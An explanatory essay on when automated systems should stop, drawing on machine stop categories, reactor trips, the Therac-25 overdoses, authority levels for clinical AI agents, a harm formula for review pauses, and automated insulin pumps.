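# When automated systems should stop: interruptibility in safety-critical automation and in AI for health and care

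## What does it mean for an automated process to stop safely?

An automated process is interruptible if a person or a protective device can halt it, or pause it partway, without the interruption itself causing unacceptable harm. Engineers who design factory machines, power stations and vehicles have worked on this for decades and written standards for it. The work is more recent in medicine, where software now suggests diagnoses, prepares orders, answers patients' questions and, in a pilot in the US state of Utah, renews prescriptions. Someone has to decide when such software should pause before its next step and wait for a person.

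When a worker walks into the reach of a robot arm on an assembly line, a sensor detects the worker and the arm has to stop. The simplest way is to cut the power at once, but a fast, heavy arm may coast without power. The IRC5, a controller for industrial robots, by default uses the motors to brake the arm and then removes the power after about a second, according to the *Protective stop and emergency stop* section of its manual. The arm can then stay still for days without hurting anyone.

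Stopping safely is harder for software that handles repeat prescriptions for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so patients need regular blood tests. Suppose the software holds a patient's next prescription because a test is overdue. It has stopped as completely as the robot arm did, but the patient is still ill. If the tablets run out, the protection fades over several days. If the patient has tablets left and keeps taking them, nobody knows whether the dose is still right.

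The aim in both cases is a safe state, which Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". In practice, the system must also be able to stay in that state for as long as needed. They cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that the safe state belongs to the object under control, not to the computer that controls it. This distinction matters a good deal in medicine. The robot arm is safe when its computer is idle because a motionless arm is harmless, but the warfarin patient may still be at risk when the computer is idle.

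A pause condition is a rule stating what observation makes an automated process hold its next step, such as an overdue blood test that holds a prescription. At a review gate, the process waits for a person to approve, change or reject the prescription. Escalation means passing the case to someone with the authority to decide it. The default during the pause is what the patient gets in the meantime, which might be the old dose, a few days' supply or nothing.

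Stops also differ in how hard they are to get past. A hard stop blocks an action until someone else agrees to it, while a soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss. An AI model can also abstain, meaning it declines to answer when its estimated uncertainty is too high. Abstention is only as reliable as the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

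### An action, a recommendation, a deployment

Stopping an AI system can mean stopping a single action, the effect of a recommendation, or the whole deployment, and a method that works for one can be useless for another.

A single action is easiest to stop before it begins. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, distinguishes drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval from placing the orders autonomously, and recommends human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions. Stopping an action partway through may be worse than either finishing it or never starting it. For example, a machine that stops halfway through turning a patient in bed leaves the patient in a position no one intended. Liu and Liu (2026) use patient repositioning as their illustration in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, and treat interruptibility as one of four criteria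 for a recoverable failure. The other three are that someone can detect the failure, that clinicians can reverse it or compensate for it, and that its consequences stay within bounds. They recommend that hospitals restrict, redesign or refuse to authorise machines that do not meet these criteria.

A recommendation is different because it changes what someone believes, and deleting the message does not remove the belief. Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* that reassurance may change whether a patient seeks help even if someone later corrects it.

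Liu and Liu's worked case is also about warfarin. An AI agent (software that carries out a series of steps on its own) is managing a patient who is travelling when a blood test falls due. It postpones the test, continues the approved dose, reports that the last result was in range, and closes the task. A clinician might defend each step, but closing the task may remove the only reminder of the postponed test and leave nobody responsible for it. Halting the agent at that point would achieve little, because the danger is now that nobody will follow up on the test. Liu and Liu therefore separate reversibility (whether anyone can undo an action) from recoverability (whether anyone can still steer the patient's care back to an acceptable course). They propose suspending the agent's power to act while keeping the monitoring, the list of outstanding obligations and the route to a human running.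 This is so far only a design on paper, and they say its thresholds still need clinical specification and testing.

Stopping a whole deployment means withdrawing a system from every patient at once. This makes sense when the fault lies in the system and could recur with any patient, but it also means that patients lose the system's benefits.

All of this turns on what counts as harm. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, confines harm to physical injury and damage to health, and Stolte and colleagues note that it excludes damage to property or reputation. A leaked diagnosis would not register. Health and care need something wider:

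- Harm to bodily welfare is injury, illness, pain or loss of function, including what follows from treatment that comes late or never.
- Harm to privacy occurs when information about a person's body, health or life at home reaches someone, or serves a purpose, that the person did not agree to and would not reasonably expect.
- Harm to dignity occurs when a system treats a person as someone whose standing and wishes do not matter, for instance by exposing or deceiving them, or by deciding about them with no explanation and no way to object.

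The injury from a wrong dose often develops over days, which leaves time to intervene, but a disclosure of information is complete immediately. Stopping the process afterwards can only limit how far the information spreads.

### How industry builds a stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories. A category 0 stop works "by immediate removal of power to the machine actuators" (the motors and other parts that move the machine), as quoted in a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop. In category 1, the power stays on to brake the machine and goes off once it is at rest, as with the IRC5. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* explains that in category 2 the power stays on after the machine has stopped. The machine can then keep holding up a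 load, for example. NFPA 79, the corresponding US standard, uses the same numbering, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

Category 0 depends on almost nothing except the switch that cuts the power, but the machine may coast. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warn people to stay out of the zone of operation until the coasting ends. Category 1 avoids most of the coasting but needs a working brake and controller for another second or so. An emergency stop has to be one of these two, and the manufacturer chooses between them by assessing the machine's risks. According to JVL, the emergency stop must also override every other function and create no other hazards. Resetting it must not restart the machine until someone gives a separate command.

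The automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor is called a trip, a term now used for any halt triggered when a measured value crosses a limit. Instruments measure quantities such as coolant pressure and the rate of fission, and when one crosses its limit, the protection system inserts neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. In many reactors electromagnets hold the rods up, so they fall under their own weight if the power fails. The chain reaction ends within seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of full power and still around half a percent a day later. Pumps must carry that heat away. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors tripped correctly when the earthquake struck, but melted down because they later lost cooling.

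So a design can be safe against one kind of failure but not another. Stolte and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation. They found that car engineers used terms much more loosely, with some applying "fail-operational" to systems that others would call degraded, and they proposed stricter definitions.

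Their scheme starts from a particular combination of faults, *f*. They write o(*f*) = 1 if a system with those faults is in a safe state and still doing its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. They then compare its available performance, p_a(*f*), with the nominal performance, p_nom, of a system without faults:

- Fail-operational: o(*f*) = 1 and p_a(*f*) ≥ p_nom. The system carries on as well as before.
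- Fail-degraded: o(*f*) = 1 and p_a(*f*) < p_nom. A car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish a trip slowly, is of this kind.
- Fail-safe: o(*f*) = 0. The system gives up its job and goes to a well-defined safe condition.
- Fail-unsafe: o(*f*) = −1.

Their example is a car with electronic steering, in which two motors, A and B, turn the wheels. Motor A develops a fault and goes limp, applying no force. Motor A by itself is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B is weaker but still adequate, the steering is fail-degraded. Without motor B, the same fault would leave a moving car without steering, even though motor A is fail-safe. Similarly, when prescription software halts on an error, the patient's safety depends on whether a pharmacist or doctor has the time and information to take over. Engineers aim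 for fail-operational designs when no inactive state is safe for the whole system, as with a ventilator that breathes for a patient.

### False stops and voting

A trip relies on sensors, which can stop the process when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip, or miss a real fault. Designers can reduce these errors by adding sensors and choosing how many must agree before the process stops.

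| Rule for stopping | False stops | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two out of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

When either of two sensors can stop the process, a fault goes undetected only if both miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. But either sensor can also trigger a false stop, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. Two-out-of-three voting fails only if at least two sensors err at once. The probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or just under 0.03%, for misses and the same for false stops.

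Even these small percentages of false stops matter, because real faults are usually rare. If one run in a thousand has a real fault, a single sensor produces about ten false stops for every true one, and the either-of-two rule produces about twenty. Two-out-of-three voting produces roughly three true stops for every false one. People who work beside the single-sensor machine soon learn that a stop usually means nothing, an effect hospital staff call alert fatigue.

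But the calculation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the sensors err independently. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a faulty calibration reference. That cause alone produces an error 0.1% of the time, however the votes are counted, and raises the two-out-of-three error rate from 0.03% to about 0.12%. If the sensors share all their errors, the rate is back at 1%, the same as with a single sensor.

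Copies of one AI model are far from independent checks on each other. They have the same training and therefore the same gaps, so if one copy has never learned that two drugs interact, neither have the others. A vote among copies can remove errors caused by the randomness in how models generate answers, but not errors the model makes consistently. Putting the check in a separate piece of software helps only partly because, as Liu and Liu caution, separate architecture does not eliminate shared failures. A human reviewer who has read the model's answer is not fully independent either. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should have led one to reject it, makes the reviewer likely to repeat the machine's errors.

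### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven were installed in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

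The machine had two ways of stopping when it detected an error. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator only had to press P, for "proceed", to resume treatment with the previous settings. That keystroke both cleared the stop and restarted the beam, which IEC 60204-1 rules out for emergency stops. The operator could do this up to five times before the machine suspended treatment. The pause was a soft stop. The suspend was stricter, but it was still not a hard stop, because the operator could do the reset without anyone else's agreement.

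Pauses were routine. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that it was "not out of the ordinary for something to stop the machine", and that her instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

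In Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985, the machine shut down after five seconds, displayed "no dose" and paused. The operator pressed P, which was standard procedure, and the machine shut down again. The operator retried four times in all, and after the fifth pause the machine suspended treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the machine treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated the patient's dose at between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads. The patient died of her cancer in November. The autopsy noted that, had she lived, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

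More is known about the accident in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, because the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, later worked out how to reproduce the fault. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, then changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds. Only part of the software registered the change, so the machine combined settings for two different treatments. The console displayed "Malfunction 54", indicated a pause, and reported a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. According to Leveson in *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work. Neither the video nor the audio link to the treatment room was working, and the operator pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam came on again. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

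The P key explains only part of the harm. Later simulations indicated that the fault could deliver 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, so the first burst had probably done grave harm before the machine paused. The operator also saw a reading that indicated an underdose, and resuming was reasonable on that evidence. Leveson and Turner explain that the reading was wrong because the ion chambers, which measured the beam, saturated under its intensity and indicated a low dose. More chambers of the same kind would have saturated too, so no voting rule could have corrected the measurement. The habit of pressing P to resume turned one exposure into two, and perhaps into five at Hamilton.

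AECL had a chance to change this before Tyler. After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked it to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL instead cut the permitted number of retries from five to three. The automatic shutdown was also biased toward keeping the beam on, because it needed three consecutive high readings, which took 300 milliseconds. This form of voting over time avoids some false stops but gives the patient more radiation when the stop is real. After Tyler, AECL planned to shut the beam off on a single high reading and to add a circuit that could do this without the software. Under pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it also agreed to make dose malfunctions suspend treatment.

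An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error but injured nobody, because independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on when the error occurred. At a University of Chicago centre, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped, as often as three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using the machine. He traced the shutdowns to the unusual ways the students edited the settings, and then to the software error. The centre had put up with the shutdowns as a nuisance ever since it acquired the machine, but they were protecting against a real hazard. Loosening the protection to prevent them would have recreated the danger of the Therac-25.

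A second accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 involved a different software error and another press of the P key. The FDA then concluded that it could not rely on repairing errors one at a time. In February it asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment on the Therac-25, except for patients whose need for treatment outweighed the risk. Leveson and Turner record that this halt to the whole deployment lasted until August.

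### Where case-by-case approval ends

A person started every treatment on the Therac-25. Clinical AI may remove that step, so it helps to state how much authority a system has. Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of authority in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR).

| Level | Name | Who authorises the action |
|---|---|---|
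| A0 | Informational support | The system supplies information; people decide and act |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system recommends; people decide and act |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares an action; a person authorises it for that case before release |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system acts within set limits, without approval of the individual case |
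| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system manages care adaptively, without approval of the individual case |

Up to A2, a person must approve every action the system prepares. From A3 onward, a person sees a case before the system acts only if a pause condition sends it to them, so if the condition is badly chosen, no routine approval will catch the cases it misses.

The levels apply to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can sit at several. The same software might be at A3 for rescheduling a blood test and at A1 for changing a dose. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, recommend deliberately dividing the work this way, with the AI acting alone on cases that meet set criteria and only supporting clinicians on the rest. A more capable system does not necessarily sit at a higher level.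 *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that a highly capable system has little delegated authority if a clinician must approve each step, and *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* reserves a bottom tier for tasks that physicians should not delegate. The JMIR scale is a proposal, and the paper presenting it calls for independent evaluation of, among other things, whether different people would put the same system at the same level.

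Utah's lawmakers may soon draw a similar line in statute. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft, published by the state's AI office on 24 November 2026, that sorts clinical AI by what happens before a clinician decides. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision, which corresponds roughly to A2 and below. A directive system acts under an approved protocol, and the provider reviews the action afterwards. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient.

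A signed form may not meet that definition. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of published studies, argues that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that oversight was effective. The reviewer also needs enough information, time, competence and independence, and must be able in practice to interrupt or end the process. The Tyler operator had the authority to stop treatment and a key to resume it, but she could not see her patient and her dose reading was wrong.

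## When does stopping do more harm than carrying on?

When a person must review every output of an AI system before it is used, the review protects patients from wrong outputs, but it makes every patient wait. Reviewers also reject some correct outputs. Designers can compare the expected harm with and without review by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results.

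### Weighing a pause

Suppose software proposes a new dose, and a hospital must either apply it at once or hold it for a pharmacist to review. If *p* is the probability that the dose is wrong and *L* is the harm a wrong dose would cause, the expected harm without review is *p·L*.

With review, every patient bears *D*, the harm of the delay. The pharmacist corrects a wrong dose with probability *c*, so a wrong dose still gets through with probability *p*(1−*c*). The pharmacist also rejects a right dose with probability *f*, which causes a harm *M*. The total is *D* + *p*(1−*c*)*L* + (1−*p*)*fM*, and the pause pays when this is less than *p·L*. Subtracting *p*(1−*c*)*L* from both sides leaves:

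*p·c·L* > *D* + (1−*p*)·*f·M*

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the harm that the pause causes. The following numbers are invented and use a scale where a wrong dose counts as 100. In the first row, *p* = 2%, *c* = 0.6, *L* = 100, *D* = 0.5, *f* = 5% and *M* = 4.

| Case | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 4 ≈ 0.70 | Pause |
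| Longer delay, *D* = 2 | 1.2 | 2 + 0.196 ≈ 2.20 | Carry on |
| Weaker reviewer, *c* = 0.3 | 0.02 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.6 | 0.70 | Carry on |

With the other values unchanged, pausing does more harm than carrying on once *D* rises above about 1.0 or *c* falls below about 0.35. A hospital can estimate the delay from its own timestamps, but *c* is harder to estimate because someone has to find the errors that the reviewer missed.

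The value of *p* depends heavily on what counts as wrong. Liu and Liu cite a benchmark, PatientAgentBench, on which AI agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored between 32% and 88% on the quality of their triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care). A hospital that estimated *p* from task completion would conclude that review had little benefit.

A hospital can also review only some of the outputs. In the case with the longer delay, reviewing every dose does more harm than good. Suppose instead that a pause condition holds only a tenth of the doses, and that this tenth contains half the errors. Among the held doses, *p* is 10%, so review prevents a harm of 6 and causes a harm of about 2.2. Among the rest, *p* is about 1.1%, so review would prevent a harm of only 0.67 while still causing about 2.2. The hospital should hold the first group and let the second through. Holding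 fewer doses also shortens the pharmacist's queue, which lowers *D* for the patients who still have to wait.

### What the patient gets in the meantime

The harm of delay, *D*, depends on what happens by default during the pause. For the patient whose warfarin prescription is on hold, *D* is very different if they have a week's tablets than if they have none, even if the pharmacist takes equally long in both cases.

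Halting the software does not halt the treatment, so designers can easily leave to chance whether the treatment continues. Liu and Liu point out that restricting an AI agent's authority "does not instruct the patient to stop taking medication". If a patient is bleeding because the dose is too high, suspending the agent leaves the patient taking that dose. Someone has to decide whether continuing or interrupting the drug is the less dangerous default, and the answer may differ between patients on the same drug.

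A pause also needs an end, because if the reviewer does not answer, the temporary arrangement becomes the treatment, and a late answer may no longer fit the patient. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a prototype that deals with late answers. An AI agent can read simulated devices, such as a ventilator, and propose a change, for example setting the oxygen concentration to 45%. The software checks that the value is within the allowed range and ties the proposal to the device's readings at that moment. If the readings change or the time limit passes, a reviewer can no longer approve the proposal. The prototype records approvals but never sends commands to devices.

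Letting a proposed ventilator change expire prevents someone from approving it an hour later, when it may no longer make sense, but it also leaves a patient who needed the change on the old setting. A working version would have to alert someone when a proposal expires unanswered.

### Harms the formula misses

The formula treats *L* as a single quantity, so it distinguishes temporary from permanent harm only if the person who sets *L* accounts for the difference. Waiting has some extra value before an irreversible action, because the patient can still have the operation tomorrow but cannot undo it. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Drugs that dissolve the clot in a stroke, for example, work only in the first hours.

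Liu and Liu propose tracking how much opportunity for correction remains, which they call the recovery margin. It includes at least biological reserve, operational reserve and epistemic reserve. Biological reserve is whether the patient's body still permits effective correction, operational reserve is whether someone can reach, test and treat the patient in time, and epistemic reserve is whether there is enough reliable information to know what to do. They advise against adding these into one score, because a good value on one should not make up for a dangerous shortfall on another. For example, a patient may be physically well and live near a laboratory, but if the last blood test result came from someone else, nobody can choose the right dose.

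This also affects when to pause. Liu and Liu distinguish the point when an agent should lose its authority from the later point when a correction becomes impossible. The gap between them must be long enough for a clinician to get the alert, work out what has happened, decide and act. If the agent pauses after the second point, *c* is zero for that correction, however good the reviewer is.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few patients. Suppose nine patients in ten suffer a delay harm of 0.2 and the tenth, who lives far from a clinic, suffers 3.2. The average is 0.5, as in the first row of the table, so the formula favours a pause. But for the tenth patient, the pause causes harm of about 3.4 and prevents only 1.2. A better default for that patient, such as a longer interim supply, may solve this while keeping the review. Liu and Liu warn that where patients cannot get timely care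 from a clinician, giving the software less authority can itself cause harm, and that rules that adapt authority to local resources may shut disadvantaged patients out of useful care.

Some harms have no common scale. For example, there is no agreed way to weigh a day without a drug against the disclosure of a psychiatric diagnosis to an employer. A hospital can apply the formula separately to bodily harm and to loss of privacy. If the results conflict, a person has to choose and give reasons, and inventing a conversion rate would only hide the fact that a choice was made.

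### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery is a good test case because the device has to choose a default many times a day, often while its user is asleep. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. With too little insulin, blood glucose rises and the body breaks down fat for energy, releasing acids called ketones. A buildup of ketones causes ketoacidosis, which can kill.

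A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. The sensor then picks up the effect, and the loop repeats. Most of these systems are "hybrid" closed loops. The review *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains that the algorithm adjusts the steady background supply (basal insulin) and, on some systems, adds corrections, but the user still has to enter the larger doses for meals. Control of the background supply is at about A3 on the authority scale from A0 to A4, because nobody approves the individual adjustments.

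The algorithms have different glucose targets. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid system on the market, has a single target of 6.7 mmol/L (120 mg/dL), according to *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People*. Its controller responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing, and allows for insulin already given. Tandem's Control-IQ predicts glucose levels and is designed to keep them within a range, normally 6.2 to 8.9 mmol/L.

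The simplest automation in insulin pumps only stops delivery. Early versions stopped it when glucose reached a low limit, but insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, so glucose could keep falling. Later pumps stop earlier, based on a forecast. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* gives the rule for Medtronic's MiniMed 640G. The pump suspends basal insulin when glucose is less than 70 mg/dL above the user's low limit and is predicted to be within 20 mg/dL of that limit in half an hour. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, the pump would suspend basal insulin for a person at 125 whose glucose is predicted to fall to 78 in half an hour.

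*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested a Tandem pump of this kind at home on 103 people aged 6 to 72. In this crossover trial, each person spent three weeks with predictive suspension and three weeks without it, in random order. The median share of time with glucose below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with suspension and 3.2% without, a difference of about nine minutes a day. Average glucose was the same in both periods, so the false stops caused no visible harm.

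A longer trial, *Reduction in hypoglycemia*, followed 154 children and adolescents for six months. Researchers randomly assigned 80 to the 640G with predictive suspension and 74 to a pump and sensor without it. At the start, both groups spent about 3% of their time with glucose below 63 mg/dL. During the trial this fell to 1.5% with suspension and 2.6% without. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the preceding months, was again similar in the two groups.

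*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of suspension systems, ten of them randomized, with a total of 1,130 participants. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave other support to three more. The evidence that these pauses reduce mild episodes of low glucose is fairly strong, though the trials mostly measured time at low glucose. Seizures and hospital admissions are much rarer, and trials of 55 to 247 people are too small to provide much evidence about them.

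An automated system that can only withhold insulin protects against low blood sugar but leaves the user to manage highs. In *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 109 people who had used a full closed loop for six months either to keep it or to switch to predictive suspension alone. Over the next three months, those who kept the closed loop spent 67.6% of their time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 60.4% for those who switched.

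Medtronic pumps with low-glucose suspension resume insulin delivery by themselves after at most two hours if the user does nothing. Otherwise, a person who slept through the alarm could go all night without insulin. A factory machine, by contrast, must stay off after an emergency stop until someone restarts it.

The time limit matters because pumps deliver only rapid-acting insulin. People who inject also take a long-acting insulin, which keeps working if they miss a dose. Without long-acting insulin, ketones can develop within four to six hours, according to *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*. In the formula, *D* is close to zero for the first hour or two of a suspension and then climbs steeply.

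A hospital case shows what can happen when a pause has no automatic end. *A Case of Multifactorial Diabetic Ketoacidosis Acquired in the Intensive Care Unit* (Ward, Fiza and colleagues, 2019) describes a 61-year-old man with type 2 diabetes who was recovering from heart surgery. Staff reasonably stopped his insulin drip when his glucose fell to 69 mg/dL. About three hours later his glucose had risen to 182, and the protocol required them to restart the drip at half the previous rate. They did not restart it or record the hourly glucose checks that the protocol also required. The next recorded reading, some seven and a half hours later, was 471, and he had ketoacidosis.

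The patient had been without the drip for 11 hours. His ketoacidosis resolved seven hours after the diagnosis, and he eventually went home. Ward and colleagues think that the stress of illness, several drugs and low phosphate also contributed, and a consultant mainly blamed a heart drug, so the pause was probably one of several causes. Even so, the hospital had a rule for restarting but relied on a busy team to remember it.

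When an automated insulin pump loses its glucose readings, it can no longer determine whether the user needs more insulin or less. Insulet's Omnipod 5 switches to its "Automated: Limited" mode after 20 minutes without data, according to the regulatory summary published by Innolitics. In this mode the user gets no more than the preprogrammed basal rate, and full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives.

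An insulin pump with a fail-degraded design stops adjusting the dose when it loses the glucose sensor's signal, but keeps delivering background insulin. Stopping altogether would lead to ketoacidosis, and continuing at a high rate could cause dangerously low blood sugar. The pump does stop completely when it predicts low blood sugar, because that prediction is good evidence that the user has too much insulin, and a lost signal is not.

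If an insulin pump fails, the last backup is an insulin pen. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a British guideline, advises all pump users to keep one for emergencies. It notes that manufacturers can typically replace a broken pump within 24 hours. That is several times longer than the body takes to start producing ketones without insulin.

*Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* covers ten years at a Norwegian university hospital and attributes 24 of 306 admissions for ketoacidosis to insulin pump failure. Three of those patients were using automated systems. These counts don't show how often pumps fail, because that depends on how many people in the area wore one. Forgotten or omitted insulin caused 91 admissions, so going back to manual treatment also has dangers.

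### When the automation keeps handing back control

In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019) followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for three months. The 670G left automatic mode and returned control to its user an average of 5.8 times a week per child, mostly because glucose had stayed high for too long, the sensor had failed a self-check, or someone had missed a calibration (a fingerstick blood test that corrects the sensor).

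Each of these exits was defensible. An algorithm should not keep dosing from a sensor that may be wrong, and persistently high glucose may mean that the insulin is not getting through. The children's glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 65% of the time with automation, up from 56% in the two weeks before it, and none had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis during the three months. The study had no control group, and the families' regular contact with the researchers probably helped.

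In ordinary use, many people stopped using automatic mode. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 people who started the 670G at a clinic. Of the 68 with first-week data, 67 had started automatic mode successfully. By three months at least 28% of the 79 had stopped using it, and by one year 33% had. Sixteen of the 26 who had stopped by then gave sensor problems as a reason. A few mentioned trouble getting supplies, fear of low blood sugar, a preference for injections, or sports.

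Younger users did no better. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports a study led by Cari Berget of the Barbara Davis Center for Diabetes in Colorado. After six months, only about half of the children and young adults were still using automatic mode, and 30% had stopped using the system altogether. Berget attributed the difficulty to the "high workload" that users perceived.

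The formula counts each pause separately, so it leaves out their combined effect. A single exit might mean a fingerstick and a few hours of less precise dosing for a child. If repeated exits lead the family to give up the system, the child also loses the benefit of the automation on every later day. In the study of 105 children, that benefit was about two more hours a day in the target range, if the whole improvement came from the automation. A designer who tightens a sensor check should therefore count both the bad doses it prevents and the people who will switch the system off because of it.

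Medtronic's next system, the 780G, interrupted people much less. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users, who averaged 0.9 exits from automatic mode a week and spent 94% of their time in it. The system triggered 0.4 of those exits, and users triggered the rest. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, describes the 780G as much more usable and lists sensor alerts, calibrations and excess alarms among the main reasons people had abandoned the 670G.

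The comparison was not randomized, and the 780G's first users may have been unusually committed. The 780G also has a different algorithm, which can add correction doses, so glucose may spend less time at the levels that forced the 670G out of automatic mode. Still, a roughly sixfold drop in exits is hard to explain by the choice of users alone. It suggests that a better device can need fewer stops without ignoring the conditions that call for them.

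### A recall over pumps that shut down

Tandem's iPhone app for the t:slim X2 insulin pump displays information from the pump and gives the user limited control over it. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* reports that version 2.7, released in February 2024, could repeatedly crash and be relaunched by the phone's operating system. The extra Bluetooth traffic from each cycle drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

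The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. It covered 85,863 devices in the United States, and by 15 April 2024 there were 224 reports of injury and none of death. That is about one report for every 380 devices, but such reports miss some injuries and may include others with a different cause.

Restarting a crashed app is normally harmless and often helpful, but here it turned a fault in a convenience feature into a loss of treatment, because the app and the insulin supply depended on the same battery. A hazard analysis that treated the app as only a display would have missed this. The pump's shutdown was also not a safe state in the engineering sense, because its user could not go long without insulin.

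The company and the regulator also had to choose a default, and they let people keep using the pumps. Stopping would have meant that many users had to change their whole treatment at short notice. Tandem told customers to update the app, charge the pump at the first low-battery alert, check the charge before going to sleep and carry backup insulin. This advice let users keep the benefits of the pump but gave them another task, and it was least likely to protect someone who forgot to charge the pump before bed.

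Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged in August that some customers' batteries were still running down after the first update, and it released another version on 20 August. In October it asked customers to delete and reinstall that version, according to the FDA recall record. If users had stopped automation in March until the problem was fully solved, they would have gone without it for more than half a year.

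### Fallback modes and current devices

The FDA uses the term "physiologic closed-loop" for devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment in response, such as insulin systems and some ventilators and anaesthesia machines. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises manufacturers on their design, testing and labelling. RegDesk, a regulatory-information site, quotes a definition of fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating.

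The fallback begins only when the device detects a problem. A device that relies on a faulty sensor stays in its normal mode, as the Therac-25 did with its saturated ion chambers. The guidance also warns of automation bias and complacency, because a user who has stopped paying attention may be slow to take over when the device falls back.

The guidance is not binding, but other rules for insulin controllers are. In December 2019 the FDA created a category for software that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and sends them to a pump, and attached "special controls", which are safety requirements specific to that kind of device. The agency's matching rule for pumps requires manufacturers to keep treatment safe when the pump loses contact with its controller and when contact returns. Manufacturers can choose how to do this, for example with a fixed basal rate, as long as tests show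 that the pump handles the interruption properly.

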